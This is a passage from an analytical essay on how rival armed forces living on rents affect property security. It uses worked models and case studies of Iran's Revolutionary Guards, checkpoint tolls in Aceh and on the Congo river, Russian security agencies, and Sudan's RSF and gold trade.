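Privileges can also keep rival forces from fighting each other, as in the limited access orders that Douglass North described with John Wallis and Barry Weingast. Suppose two forces each take half of the $60 million a year that a port yields. A war would halve the port's trade and cost each side $5 million. With an even chance of winning the whole port, each can expect

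0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10,

in millions, which is much less than the 30 it has. Neither attacks. But if one of them had been getting only 8, it would fight. North and his co-authors therefore argue that the division of privileges has to match the division of armed strength, and that peace is in danger when one side grows stronger and its share does not.

The risk of war also depends on whether the income would continue during the fighting. If the port were a mine that produced as much in wartime as in peace, each force could expect 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25 from a war, and a small shift in strength would be enough to start one. Sudanese gold is more like this mine than like the port.

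The argument explains why a ruler might want his rivals to own things that war would ruin. It is hard to test, because anyone can explain a peace by saying that the rents were large enough and a war by saying that they were too small. Another objection is that privileges give armed men the money to become independent. In the earlier example, a force with a 30 per cent chance of a successful coup needed 16 to stay loyal. If the ruler gives it a concession worth 10 more, and it spends part of the proceeds on armoured vehicles that raise its chance to 40 per cent, it will need 28. That is an increase of 12, which the concession of 10 does not cover.

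A commander who pays his men from his own concession becomes their patron, and they may then care more about his survival than the ruler's. Even so, a force rich enough to ignore the ruler may still keep the peace with its rivals.

### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps began after the 1979 revolution as a force to protect the new regime. Ma (2026), in *Iran’s Islamic Revolutionary Guard controls a sprawling business empire*, describes its units as parallel to the conventional forces and outside them, which makes it a very large counterweight. It had little business of its own until the war with Iraq ended in 1988. President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani then brought its engineers into rebuilding the country. Jalilvand (2026), in *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state*, writes that Rafsanjani wanted to use their skills and steer them away from politics.

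Business did not keep the Guards out of politics. They gained contracts through political patronage under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and later took over projects that foreign companies had abandoned because of sanctions. Their engineering firm, Khatam al-Anbiya, has built refineries, a railway line, a dam and a gas pipeline, and according to Ynetnews it oversees hundreds of affiliated companies. Ma cites a 2024 report by the defence intelligence firm Janes that the Guards smuggle alcohol, narcotics, weapons and tobacco. The Clingendael think tank estimated that foundations linked to the Guards made up more than half of Iran's GDP in 2013. Jalilvand, also writing for Clingendael, warns that any such percentage is hard to give because the data are unreliable.

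Oil has become the most important of these rents. Six specialists interviewed by Reuters in late 2024 estimated that the Guards controlled up to half of Iran's oil exports, compared with 20 per cent three years before, as The Media Line reported. They controlled everything from the tankers that secretly carry the crude to the front companies that sell it, mostly to China, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards Extend Control Over Tehran’s Oil Exports, Sources Say* (2024). The government also pays its forces in oil. Iran International's *Khamenei, IRGC boost share of Iran’s oil revenues and state assets* describes a budget law that enlarged the military's share of export revenue. *Tax Increase in Iran to Finance the IRGC and Religious Institutions*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, calculates that a draft budget would raise the Guards' share from 30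 to 50 per cent, or more than $13 billion a year. These budget figures are not comparable with the export estimates, which cover oil the Guards handle rather than proceeds they keep. A government under sanctions might hand over crude instead of dollars because it has trouble selling the oil, while the Guards have the ships and the buyers.

Jalilvand argues that this arrangement has reversed the dependence between the Guards and the state. The Guards once relied on the state for contracts and favourable exchange rates. Now the state relies on the Guards for foreign currency that they collect but that nominally belongs to the state. The secrecy that hides these networks from American officials also hides them from Iran's own institutions.

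The Guards' privileges seem to have tied them to the Islamic Republic more than to Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader under whom they had grown rich. After an American and Israeli strike killed him on 28 February 2026, they helped to install his son Mojtaba in March, Ynetnews reports. By June, Jalilvand judged that the war had strengthened them. They were well placed to win reconstruction contracts, and sanctions evasion had become more valuable. Jalilvand adds that opening the economy to foreign competition would threaten their position, which gives them a reason to resist both a new regime and a far-reaching deal between the present one and the United States.

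By late November the American naval blockade had severely cut Iran's oil exports, and the authorities had begun rolling power cuts, according to Stephen N R in *Iran’s quiet power shift*. The Guards' oil income has presumably fallen too, but their political position has not weakened. In August Mojtaba Khamenei, who has not appeared in public since the strike, chose Mohsen Rezaei as his representative on the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei, who commanded the Guards from 1981 to 1997, became the council's secretary and has since appointed officials to oversee energy, infrastructure and food supplies, which civilian ministries usually manage.

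Observers disagree about whether the Guards are using Khamenei or he is using them. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, said on 5 December 2026 that the Guards were running Iran and suggested that they could remove Khamenei if they chose. He did not disclose his evidence, and Stephen N R, in *‘They are calling the shots’*, notes that the appointments could equally be Khamenei's way of consolidating his authority through men he trusts. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, sees Rezaei's rise as part of the new leader's consolidation of power. The Guards have left Khamenei in place, but this does not show which view is right, because they might gain very little by removing him even if they could. They already sell much of the oil, and one of their former commanders runs the security council.

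## What several armed forces do to property

Most armed forces that live on rents take them from businesses at home, although Iran's Revolutionary Guards earn much of their money from oil exports. A mill owner whose lorries pass the posts of four forces may have to pay all four, but one of them may also protect her from the others.

### Toll stacking

When several bribe-takers act independently, they often charge a business more in total than a single one would. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, linked very high levels of corruption to weak governments that do not control their own agencies. They treat a bribe as a price, and their reasoning applies equally well to soldiers at a roadblock.

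Suppose that *Q* = 100 − *P* lorry trips a month are worth making on a road where the tolls add up to *P*. If one force controls the road, it earns *P*(100 − *P*), which is highest at a toll of 50, and 50 trips survive. Now a presidential guard sets up its own post beside the army's. Each force chooses its toll while taking the other's as given. If the army charges *b* and the guard charges *a*, the guard earns

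*a* × (100 − *a* − *b*),

which is highest when *a* = (100 − *b*)/2. The army makes the same calculation, so both charge 33.3 and a lorry pays 66.7 to get through. With *n* forces the total is 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Independent takers | Toll each | Total toll | Trips that survive | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

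The forces lose money along with the traders, because each sets its toll to maximize its own revenue and ignores what the others lose when a higher toll reduces the number of trips. Four forces that charge 20 earn 400 each. If they all charged 12.5, they would earn 625 each. But a force that charged 31.25 while the other three kept to 12.5 would earn about 977, so an agreement to charge 12.5 would be hard to keep.

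Counterbalancing makes such an agreement even harder. Generals cannot easily settle on a tariff when any meeting between them looks like a plot, and a ruler who wants them to distrust one another will not encourage them to try. He could set the tolls himself. *Corruption Lecture*, Olken's slides for a course at MIT, mentions the idea that corruption was more efficient under Suharto in Indonesia, and in Communist Russia, than it was afterwards, when control was less centralised. But a ruler who tries this has to find out what his soldiers really charge on a road 500 kilometres away, and they have good reason not to tell him.

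### Soldiers and lorries in Aceh

The best test of toll stacking comes from Indonesia. In August 2005 the government made peace with separatist rebels in Aceh province, and by the following January it had withdrawn 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed there. Many of them had manned checkpoints where lorry drivers paid to pass. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, used the withdrawal to study how the remaining officers changed their prices.

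Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors rode along on 304 trips, blending in with the drivers' assistants, and saw more than 6,000 illegal payments. The payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned. At a checkpoint the driver usually handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 of these transactions.

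The road from Meulaboh to Medan starts in Aceh and ends in North Sumatra, where the withdrawal did not apply. During the survey, the number of checkpoints on the Aceh part fell from about 31 to fewer than 3, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12. The officers in North Sumatra had the same posts and lorries as before but far fewer rivals up the road, and the average amount they took from each lorry rose.

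Olken and Barron measured the response as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the average payment when the number of checkpoints on the route changes by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 0 would mean that officers ignored the other posts. At −1, the remaining officers would recover everything the missing ones used to take, as they would if one person set the total. The published estimates for checkpoint payments range from about −0.55 to −0.79. The article's introduction gives −0.54 to −0.81, and the −0.81 matches an estimate in an earlier version, Olken and Barron (2007).

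Drivers therefore gained less from the withdrawal than the drop in checkpoints would suggest. They reported stopping at an average of 90 checkpoints before it and 18 afterwards. With an elasticity of −0.55, that 80 per cent reduction cut their checkpoint payments by only 51 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether the officers coordinated their prices. Most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out −1, and the 2009 article draws no conclusion about coordination from them, although the 2007 version did. Even an elasticity near −1 would not have been strong evidence of coordination, because in the linear example above, a fall from 42 posts to 15 would produce an elasticity of about −0.96 without any coordination.

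A comparison between districts is more informative. A 10 per cent reduction in posts was associated with payments about 6 or 7 per cent lower. If a district's police or army commander had fixed the total price of crossing it, removing some of his posts would have left that total unchanged. Olken and Barron therefore take the fall as evidence that each post set its own price, even though both the army and the police organise their forces by district.

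Later posts on the Meulaboh road also charged more, with prices rising by about 16 per cent from one end to the other. Suppose an officer can extract 30 per cent of what the rest of the trip is worth to the driver. At the last post, a trip worth 100 yields 30. The officer at the post before it knows that only 70 will be left, so he gets 21. The mill owner is like a driver near his destination. She has already spent the money, so whoever arrives after the mill is running can take the most. The pattern did not appear on the other road in the study, where many lorries may have been going only part of the way.

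Officers also charged more for newer lorries and more valuable cargo, which makes the toll a tax on visible investment. An owner who expects this has a reason to keep an old lorry or to keep the business small.

The three main forces in Aceh were the army, the militarised police and the regular police. They were there to fight a war, not to stop one another from staging a coup. The prices they charged at roadblocks are good evidence of what happens when many armed men can each stop the same lorry. But forces that a ruler keeps to check one another may behave differently. For example, a guard force that earns money from a cement monopoly may not bother with roadblocks.

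The damage to trade may also have been small. The 2007 version by Olken and Barron estimates that the withdrawal cost corrupt officials about $1.58 million a year, while the extra trips it made possible were worth only about $28,000. On those figures, nearly all of the toll was a transfer from owners to soldiers. The estimate uses a short-run fuel elasticity from Pakistan, where a 10 per cent rise in the price of fuel reduces its use by only 1 per cent. It leaves out mills that investors decided not to build because of the tolls.

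### When the government forbids the tolls

Traders on the Congo river have to pay even more groups. Olsson, Eriksson Baaz and Martinsson (2016), in *Tolling on the River*, found more than 20 government agencies charging boats at ten stations on the way to Kinshasa. Informal taxes averaged $624 per journey, about 14 per cent of variable costs and nine times the monthly wage of a public official. The agencies included the marines, the river police and the intelligence service, as well as public funds for promoting tourism and culture.

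Most of these stations grew out of a military deployment. In 1998, at the start of the second Congo war, the army stationed marines along the river. After the war their positions became administrative posts, and other agencies moved in beside them. The number of posts between the town of Oshwe and Kinshasa rose from one under President Mobutu to seven by 2015.

In June 2014 the government tried to stop the practice with a decree, signed by nine ministers, that abolished 38 of the 59 fees on the country's waterways and barred the marines, the river police and the intelligence service from charging anything. Payments continued despite the decree. Agencies still allowed to charge took more near Kinshasa, where traders had the most to lose, while the banned agencies took more upstream, far from the ministers. Olsson and colleagues had expected this, because officials who fear punishment will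 avoid collecting money near the seat of government.

The decree evidently influenced where officers charged tolls, but did not stop them from charging. A ruler who depends on the marines to check the army would be even less willing to punish them. He also cannot count on higher pay to end the tolls. Olsson and colleagues cite research on lorries in Ghana and Burkina Faso which found that bribes rose after a reform intended to raise police salaries.

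### When one protector is enough

Tolls add up because the driver needs every post to let him through. But if an owner needs the help of only one force, the forces compete for her money. Suppose either the army or the guard can protect a market at a cost of 5 a month. The army asks for 20, the guard offers 15, and they undercut each other until the price is close to 5.

Olken describes evidence from Indonesia's forests that rivalry can work in this direction. The number of districts almost doubled between 2000 and 2008. Each district head could allow illegal logging in return for a bribe, so a logger who disliked one official's price could go to another. An additional district in a province was associated with about 4 per cent more deforestation in the same year, and about 8 per cent more when the following three years were included. Over the longer period, wood prices fell by about 3 per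 cent.

This was good for loggers, but the officials were selling access to timber that the loggers had no right to cut. Competition lowers the price of whatever armed men or officials sell. If a developer wants a farmer's land, two forces competing to evict the farmer will make the eviction cheaper. Rivalry between forces therefore makes property safer only if they compete mainly for the business of existing owners.

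Hiring one armed force helps an owner only if that force can keep the others away. In Aceh the army, the militarised police and the military police all ran convoys, which lorries paid between $32 and $64 to join. The convoys supposedly protected them from rebels, who by then had stopped fighting. Lorries in the convoys still had to pay the soldiers and policemen at checkpoints along the road.

A counterweight may be equally limited. A guard that can hold the palace until loyal troops arrive can do little to stop a local army commander from seizing a mill 300 kilometres away. The mill's owner would then have to pay both the guard and the commander, which is the problem of stacked tolls again.

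### Owners with an armed patron

The mill owner can improve her chances by giving an armed man a share of the profits. Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer developed this argument in a 2003 book on Mexico from 1876 to 1929. A government that cannot make a credible promise to every owner may still make one to a few, if someone powerful shares in their profits and would punish the government for taking their businesses. The favoured firms' property can then be safe even when courts are weak and governments keep falling.

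The mill from the first section cost $1 million to build and earned $150,000 a year. With a 5 per cent yearly risk of seizure and a discount rate of 10 per cent, it was worth just what it cost. Suppose the owner gives a guard commander a fifth of the income and the risk drops to 1 per cent. The mill is then worth

$120,000 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ $1.09 million

to her, so she gains from the arrangement even after paying him. A competitor without a patron may be worse off than before, because the commander now has an interest in driving her out of business. If her risk rises to 8 per cent, a mill like the first one would be worth only about $833,000 to her, and she will not build it. The favoured owner can then charge more for flour.

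To protect a firm from the ruler, a patron needs power of his own. The ruler has little to fear from seizing a firm in which his unarmed cousin holds a share, but more to fear if the shareholder commands 3,000 troops near the palace. Counterbalancing creates more such commanders, so it could in principle extend protection to more owners, with the army looking after one group of firms and the guard another. But it also means that a dispute between two flour mills can become a dispute between the armed forces that protect them.

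This kind of protection lasts only as long as the patron keeps his power. A Damascus merchant who relied on Rifaat al-Asad at the start of 1984 would have needed another patron by the end of the year. The patron may also decide to take more than a fifth. He is restrained mainly because the owner knows how to run the mill and he does not, so the owner of a complicated factory is safer than the owner of a warehouse.

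Commanders who own businesses may want secure property for everyone, since it would protect them too, but Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2015) point out in *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership* that this holds only if the ruling group lives under the same rules as other owners. Usually it does not. They quote a saying attributed to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas: "For my friends—anything, for my enemies—the law."

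Polishchuk and Syunyaev argue that members of a ruling group have more reason to protect everyone's property if they own a lot and expect to lose power. Suppose such a group could gain 20 by getting rid of independent judges, but owns assets worth 50 that its successors would seize without those judges. If the group has a 30 per cent chance of losing power, its expected loss is 15, which is less than the gain, so it gets rid of the judges. At 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to 25 and the group keeps them. The argument holds only if the courts can survive a change of ruler.

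Their data from many countries support the combined effect of turnover and ownership. But they had little direct information on what ruling groups own, so they used economic inequality and how long a regime had been in power as rough stand-ins. It is also doubtful how far the argument applies to a guard commander, who will probably trust his own soldiers to protect his assets more than he trusts a judge, at least until he loses his command.

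### How long the ruler expects to last

If an owner has no patron, the security of their property depends heavily on how far ahead the ruler looks. The economist Mancur Olson compared a securely established autocrat to a "stationary bandit", who takes a moderate share every year because he will still be there to collect the next one, whereas a bandit passing through takes everything.

Suppose a ruler can tax a mill at 10 a year or seize it once for 60. He values income next year at 0.95 of income now, and he collects the tax only while he stays in power. If his chance of surviving each year is 95 per cent, the tax is worth

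10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 102.6,

and he protects the mill. If his chance of surviving is 80 per cent, the tax is worth

10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 41.7,

and he seizes it. The two choices are equally good when he has about an 88 per cent chance of lasting another year. A counterweight that moved him from 80 to 95 per cent would therefore save the mill, provided that it really does defeat coups.

Olson and three co-authors looked for this pattern in data on autocracies. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) found that property and contract rights were better where the autocrat had been in power longer. They used his time in office as a sign of how long he could expect to remain, partly because coups become rarer the longer a ruler stays in power. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's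 first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

A ruler can gain more from taxing property than from seizing it even if his first year is dangerous. Suppose half of these attempts succeed, so that his chance of falling is 16 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 5 per cent a year after that. On his first day, the tax is worth about 88 to him, compared with the 60 he could get by seizing the mill, because the tax he hopes to collect in the later, safer years is worth so much. He has more reason to seize the mill if he expects to stay in danger, or if he needs the 60 now to pay the guards who will keep him in power through the year. The calculation leaves out the need to pay guards, which may be the more common motive.

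Other researchers have found less support for Olson. Polishchuk and Syunyaev report that some studies find better institutions under longer-serving autocrats. They also report studies finding that property is less secure where governments change less often, and that leaders change more often in economically successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. Secure property could also lengthen a ruler's tenure, since Gassebner and his co-authors found fewer coup attempts in countries where property was more secure. Clague and colleagues tested for this reverse causation and concluded that it did not explain their results.

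The larger problem with divided forces is that commanders, as well as the ruler, can take the mill. A commander whom the ruler rotates every year or two has a much shorter horizon than the ruler. Suppose he can collect 10 a year from the mill or strip it for 60, and each year has an even chance of keeping his post. The yearly payments are worth only about 19 to him. Even if the ruler expects to stay in power and sincerely wants to protect the mill, rotation gives the commander a strong reason to strip it.

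Rival forces shorten one another's horizons in the same way. A commander who is as secure as the 95 per cent ruler would value the yearly payment at 102.6 if he had the mill to himself. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that another force will seize it first, the payment is worth

10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 53.3,

and he takes the mill himself. He may prefer a working mill to an empty one and still strip it, because he does not trust his rival to leave it alone.

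### Russia's competing agencies

Russia offers a rough test of these arguments because it has a long-serving ruler and competing security agencies. Vladimir Putin has led the country, as president or prime minister, for more than 25 years. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the interior ministry and, from 2003 to 2016, a drug control service all had armed officers who could investigate businesses. If a ruler's long tenure were enough to make property secure, Russian companies should have had little to fear, and a company attacked by one agency should have been able to get help from another if rivalry protected owners.

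The state as a whole carried out the most famous seizure. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, and then presented the company with enormous tax bills. By the end of 2004 the state oil company Rosneft owned Yukos's main production business. Khodorkovsky had financed opposition parties, so the Kremlin also had a political reason to ruin him, which a comparison of tax with loot leaves out. The agencies did not obstruct one another, and an owner whom the ruler wants to ruin would probably get little help from any of them.

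Hermitage Capital, an investment fund, is a better example of a threat from below. In June 2007 interior ministry officers searched the Moscow offices of the fund and its lawyers and took company seals and documents. Hermitage says a group that included officials used them to take over three of its companies and claim a $230 million tax refund. Before the treasury paid the refund, the fund's lawyers complained to several agencies without success. Sergei Magnitsky, who had investigated the fraud for Hermitage, died in custody in 2009. The Russian authorities reject this account and accuse Hermitage of tax offences.

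If Hermitage is right, the money came from the treasury. A patient ruler ought to object when officials steal his own tax revenue, so either Putin could not control the people involved or he accepted the loss to help keep them loyal. In either case, a ruler's long horizon protects owners less than Olson's argument suggests. The political scientist Stanislav Markus, writing about Russia and Ukraine in 2015, argued more generally that officials the ruler does not control can threaten owners more than the ruler does.

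The agencies did sometimes obstruct one another. In October 2007 the FSB arrested Alexander Bulbov, a general in the drug control service. His service had helped investigate a furniture-smuggling affair in which FSB officers had come under suspicion. The head of the drug control service, Viktor Cherkesov, responded with a newspaper article warning of open conflict among the security services. Such rivalry can endanger corrupt officers, but it does not necessarily make shopkeepers safer, because an agency that collects evidence against another may use it to bargain for a share of the illicit business.

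All three cases are well known because they ended in scandal. Many other companies may have quietly used a friend in the FSB to get rid of a greedy policeman without making the newspapers. The Russian cases show that a long-serving ruler and several rival agencies do not guarantee secure property, but we cannot infer from them whether a single, unified agency would have taken more or less.

### What a second force is worth to an owner

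A direct test of how counterbalancing affects property would compare seizures before and after rulers created new forces, and De Bruin's data would supply many of the dates. Olken and Barron count checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues record payments to agencies, and Clague and colleagues count an autocrat's years in power, but none of them measures how far a ruler has divided his armed forces. The effect of counterbalancing therefore has to be inferred.

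Even a direct comparison would have the same problem as the studies of coups, because a frightened ruler may in the same month recruit a guard force and seize a mill to pay for it.

The arguments do at least identify what an owner would want to know. Suppose that under a ruler with a single, restless army the mill faces an 8 per cent yearly risk of seizure, so that it is worth about $833,000 and nobody builds it. A new guard makes the ruler secure and the risk falls to 2 per cent, but the guard charges the mill *t* thousand dollars a year. In thousands of dollars, the mill is then worth

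(150 − *t*) ÷ 0.12.

If the guard charges $20,000, the mill is worth about $1.08 million and the investor builds it. At $40,000, the mill is worth about $917,000 and she does not build it. She can pay at most $30,000, including any increase or decrease in the army's toll in response to the guard.

The most she can afford to pay the guard also depends on whether its officers leave the mill alone. If they add 3 percentage points of risk, the total is 5 per cent, and she cannot afford to pay the guard anything. An owner who shares her profits with the guard commander may avoid that extra risk, but one who shares them with the army has more reason to worry about it.

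## Sudan: a counterweight that went to war with the army

An owner who pays two armed forces relies on them not to fight each other, but in Sudan they did. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) started as a militia that President Omar al-Bashir's government hired in Darfur, in the west of the country, and became a counterweight to his army. The RSF abandoned him in 2019, seized power jointly with the army in 2021 and went to war with it in 2023, starting in the capital.

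### A militia for hire

In April 2003 Darfur rebels attacked the garrison at El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. A war in the south had already stretched Bashir's army, so his government recruited local Arab militias, the Janjaweed. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a camel trader better known as Hemedti, raised some of these men. Mailey (2025) writes in *Sudan's storm of Typhon* that the Janjaweed's campaign killed more than 200,000 people and displaced 2.5 million.

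Bashir learned early that Hemedti's loyalty depended on rewards. In 2006 Hemedti deserted with thousands of men and at least 70 heavily armed vehicles because he wanted the rank of major general, farmland and more than $150 million. But he could not find a dependable patron elsewhere, his money ran out, and he rejoined the government after six months.

In 2013 the government renamed his men the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Some laws put them under the National Intelligence and Security Service and others directly under the presidency, but either way the force had a chain of command outside the army's. It fought rebels, put down protests and checked Musa Hilal, a former Janjaweed leader who had turned against the government. It also served as a counterweight to the army. Soliman and Baldo write in *Gold and the war in Sudan* (2025) that Bashir's regime shared out partnerships with foreign investors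 between the army and the RSF to keep each in check.

Unlike the rulers in Riyadh and Damascus, who recruited their guards from groups loyal to themselves, Bashir hired a force whose loyalties were to its commander, Hemedti. Much of the RSF's leadership came from Hemedti's own people, the Rizeigat, and his brothers held key posts.

### Gold, family companies and foreign wars

Sudan lost two-thirds of its oil revenue when South Sudan became independent in 2011, and gold soon replaced oil as its main source of foreign currency. The government had controlled oil from the wells to the export terminal, but it could not control gold the same way because small-scale miners dug most of it and smugglers could carry it across the border in a bag. By one estimate, smugglers took 50 to 80 per cent of the country's gold before the war.

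Bashir let the army, the intelligence service and the RSF export gold unofficially through their own companies. The army's companies nominally belonged to the state, but the RSF's belonged to its commanders. The most important RSF company was Al-Junaid, headed by Hemedti's brother Abdelrahim, the RSF's second in command.

Its best-known mine was Jebel Amer in North Darfur, which produced an estimated 15 tonnes of gold a year at its peak. Hilal's men held the mine before the RSF and charged miners up to $105 to start work at a well and $150 a month after that. UN experts estimated that Hilal made $54 million a year from the area. Mailey writes that the RSF took over after arresting him in November 2017, while Soliman and Baldo date RSF control from 2013. They also put output in 2017 and 2018 at no more than 17 kilograms a year, which is hard to reconcile with Hilal's income unless the mine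 declined very suddenly or most of the gold went unrecorded.

The RSF also earned fees by fighting in Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The total is uncertain, but some of the RSF's accounts leaked. Global Witness' *Secret documents reveal financial network supporting Sudan's most powerful militia* (2019) describes $11 million in payments to the RSF from an apparent front company in the UAE that one of Hemedti's brothers seems to have controlled. An RSF spreadsheet recorded $40 million of spending in early 2019 on more than 1,000 vehicles, satellite phones and other equipment. Hemedti claimed to have given the central bank $1 billion.

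Global Witness called the RSF "largely self-financed". The RSF's rents did little to meet the no-coup condition, because Hemedti could expect to keep a mine that his men guarded, whoever governed in Khartoum. Bashir could take much less from him than Hafez al-Asad took from Rifaat's troops in 1984.

### The fall of Bashir

Protests over the cost of bread and fuel began in late 2018 and grew into a demand for Bashir's removal. The RSF at first helped suppress them. In April 2019 crowds camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum. On 11 April the generals removed Bashir, and Hemedti did not defend him.

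Hemedti owed his rank to Bashir, but unlike the personalist officers in Paine's model, he had his own income and foreign allies and could expect to do well under a new government. Mailey suggests this income may have emboldened him to change sides. It was probably not the only reason, since defending Bashir would have meant fighting both the protesters and the army.

On 3 June RSF troops attacked a sit-in in Khartoum and killed more than 120 people. The generals still agreed to share power with civilians. Abdalla Hamdok became prime minister, while General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, led a ruling council with Hemedti as his deputy.

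Hemedti used the transition to expand his businesses. The government ran so short of foreign currency that fuel tankers were stranded at sea. Al-Fakher, a little-known company with reported links to Hemedti, deposited $28 million to release them. In return it received Sudanese currency on terms that let it outbid other gold traders, and it soon had a near-monopoly on gold exports.

Hemedti also persuaded the government to pay $250 million for the RSF's rights to Jebel Amer, although the mine had reportedly collapsed. The package included $50 million in cash, tax exemptions and 34 per cent of Sudamin, a state company with a monopoly on importing the mercury and cyanide that gold producers need. Al-Junaid's competitors therefore had to buy these chemicals from a company that Al-Junaid partly owned.

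The civilians in government threatened the business empires of both forces. Hamdok's government wanted independent audits of state companies, including those linked to the army, and a committee was confiscating property that Bashir's allies had acquired corruptly. On 25 October 2021 Burhan and Hemedti arrested Hamdok and took power. The shared threat allowed the two rivals to cooperate, and the civilians had no third armed force to stop them.

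### The dispute over the merger

The coup removed the civilians whom both generals feared and left nobody above the two forces to divide the spoils, a role Bashir had played. The RSF now made secret deals with private gold-processing companies and expanded quickly. This alarmed the army, which allowed businessmen to extract gold with cyanide at two of its divisional headquarters.

The generals also disagreed about when the RSF should join the army. The army wanted a quick merger, and the RSF wanted to keep its autonomy for another ten years. Once Hemedti's men took orders from Burhan, Hemedti would have no way to enforce any promise about his companies.

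An illustration shows why the timetable could matter so much. Suppose the country's spoils are worth 100 a year and the RSF gets 45. A war would permanently reduce them to 80, and the RSF has a 45 per cent chance of winning them all, so fighting is worth 36 a year to it. After a merger its chance would be only 10 per cent, and the army could safely cut its share to 8. If Hemedti values next year's income at 0.8 of this year's, his options are worth:

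| Option | Value to the RSF |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 180 |
| Merge after two years | 107 |
| Merge after ten years | 205 |

He would accept the slow merger but fight to avoid the quick one. The army has reason to refuse a ten-year merger, because the RSF could spend a decade of gold income on recruits and weapons.

Burhan was also looking for a force to offset Hemedti's Rapid Support Forces. The army planned to revive the Border Guards, in which many former Janjaweed had served, under Hemedti's old rival Musa Hilal. This gave Hemedti much the same reason for alarm as the Ghanaian officers who overthrew Nkrumah had.

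The two men met on a farm outside Khartoum on 8 April 2023. Burhan asked Hemedti to withdraw troops from El Fasher and to stop moving others into the capital. Hemedti wanted Egyptian forces to leave an air base at Merowe, in the north. They seemed to agree to calm things down, but they never met again, and on 15 April their forces began fighting. The war came eighteen months after a coup in which the two forces had been allies, unlike the Dominican Republic's war of 1965, which began with a counterweight resisting a coup.

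### What the war did to owners

In the first two months the RSF captured the plant that printed Sudan's currency, the national gold refinery and the army's largest weapons factories. Its men raided banks and houses for cash and gold. Many Sudanese, especially women, keep their savings at home as gold jewellery. On 4 May, RSF troops reportedly took foreign currency and large banknotes from the Bank of Khartoum and left its doors open for gangs and civilians. The looters sent gold, cars and other valuables west to Darfur and Chad. Traders sold stolen goods so cheaply in "Dagalo markets" that some ordinary shopkeepers bought their stock there.

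Other people looted too. Prison breaks in Khartoum released some 17,000 inmates, and Mailey also blames street gangs and desperate civilians. The army bombed the currency works to stop the RSF from printing money. People who still had bank deposits sometimes paid commissions of up to 30 per cent to withdraw their cash.

Some losses have been estimated, and the figures for gum arabic come from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025).

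| Loss | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined gold at the Khartoum refinery, 2023 | 1.3 tonnes, put at $150 million | Soliman and Baldo |
| Aid organisations' property, to July 2023 | 44 warehouses and 76 offices looted; at least 188 vehicles stolen | Mailey |
| Gum arabic looted, January to June 2024 | About 3,700 tonnes, worth $14.6 million | UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan |
| Fall in gum arabic output | 90,000 tonnes a year, worth $198 million | UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan |

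The gold estimate looks too high. Sudan produced about two tonnes in the first months of the war, worth $124 million, and at that price the refinery's 1.3 tonnes would have been worth about $81 million. The last two rows suggest that a list of stolen goods leaves out most of the damage. Gum arabic is a tree sap that food companies use as a stabiliser, and Sudan supplies nearly 80 per cent of the world market. The yearly loss from lower gum production was far larger than the recorded thefts.

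RSF commanders in the city of Nyala admitted to the UN Panel that looting was widespread. They condoned it as compensation because some of their soldiers had received no salary for nearly a year. The RSF as an organisation had gold, but an unpaid fighter had little reason to leave a truckload of gum arabic alone so that someone else could collect tolls on the trade the next year.

The RSF also collected tolls. At two crossings into South Sudan, it charged about $513 for a 20-tonne truck of gum, plus $51 as *zakat*, the Islamic alms tax. The Panel's traffic figures imply fees of about $20,500 a month in the dry season, less than 1% of the monthly value of the looted gum. The Panel also heard of fees of up to $2,200 a tonne at the borders with Chad and the Central African Republic, and about $3,300 at Dabbah, on the route to Egypt. Several tolls added together could account for part of the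 difference, but the range is so wide that some of the reported fees may include other costs. The Panel could not travel to Darfur to check.

The RSF sometimes paid for what it wanted. A leader of the Rizeigat, the community the RSF trusts most, told the Panel that in October 2024 the force bought 200 four-wheel-drive vehicles from civilians in East Darfur for about $25,600 to $46,200 each. The RSF needed recruits from the area, which gave it some reason not to rob people there.

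Farmers outside that community could lose their land. The Panel reports that the RSF incited violence between communities to claim disputed territory, and Mailey reports that the RSF and allied militias drove non-Arab farmers off their fields. This land is harder to value than looted gum, but a family that cannot return to its fields loses every future harvest from them.

Property was not secure on the army's side either. In Northern state, courts repeatedly ordered a gold company, Delgo Mining, to stop operations that residents said were contaminating their homes and farms. The authorities ignored the rulings, and the governor insisted that the work continue to help finance the war. Senior officers partly run all gold mining in army-held areas, according to researchers and local miners cited in Ayin Network's *Sudan's Lead Gold Producer and the UAE* (2026).

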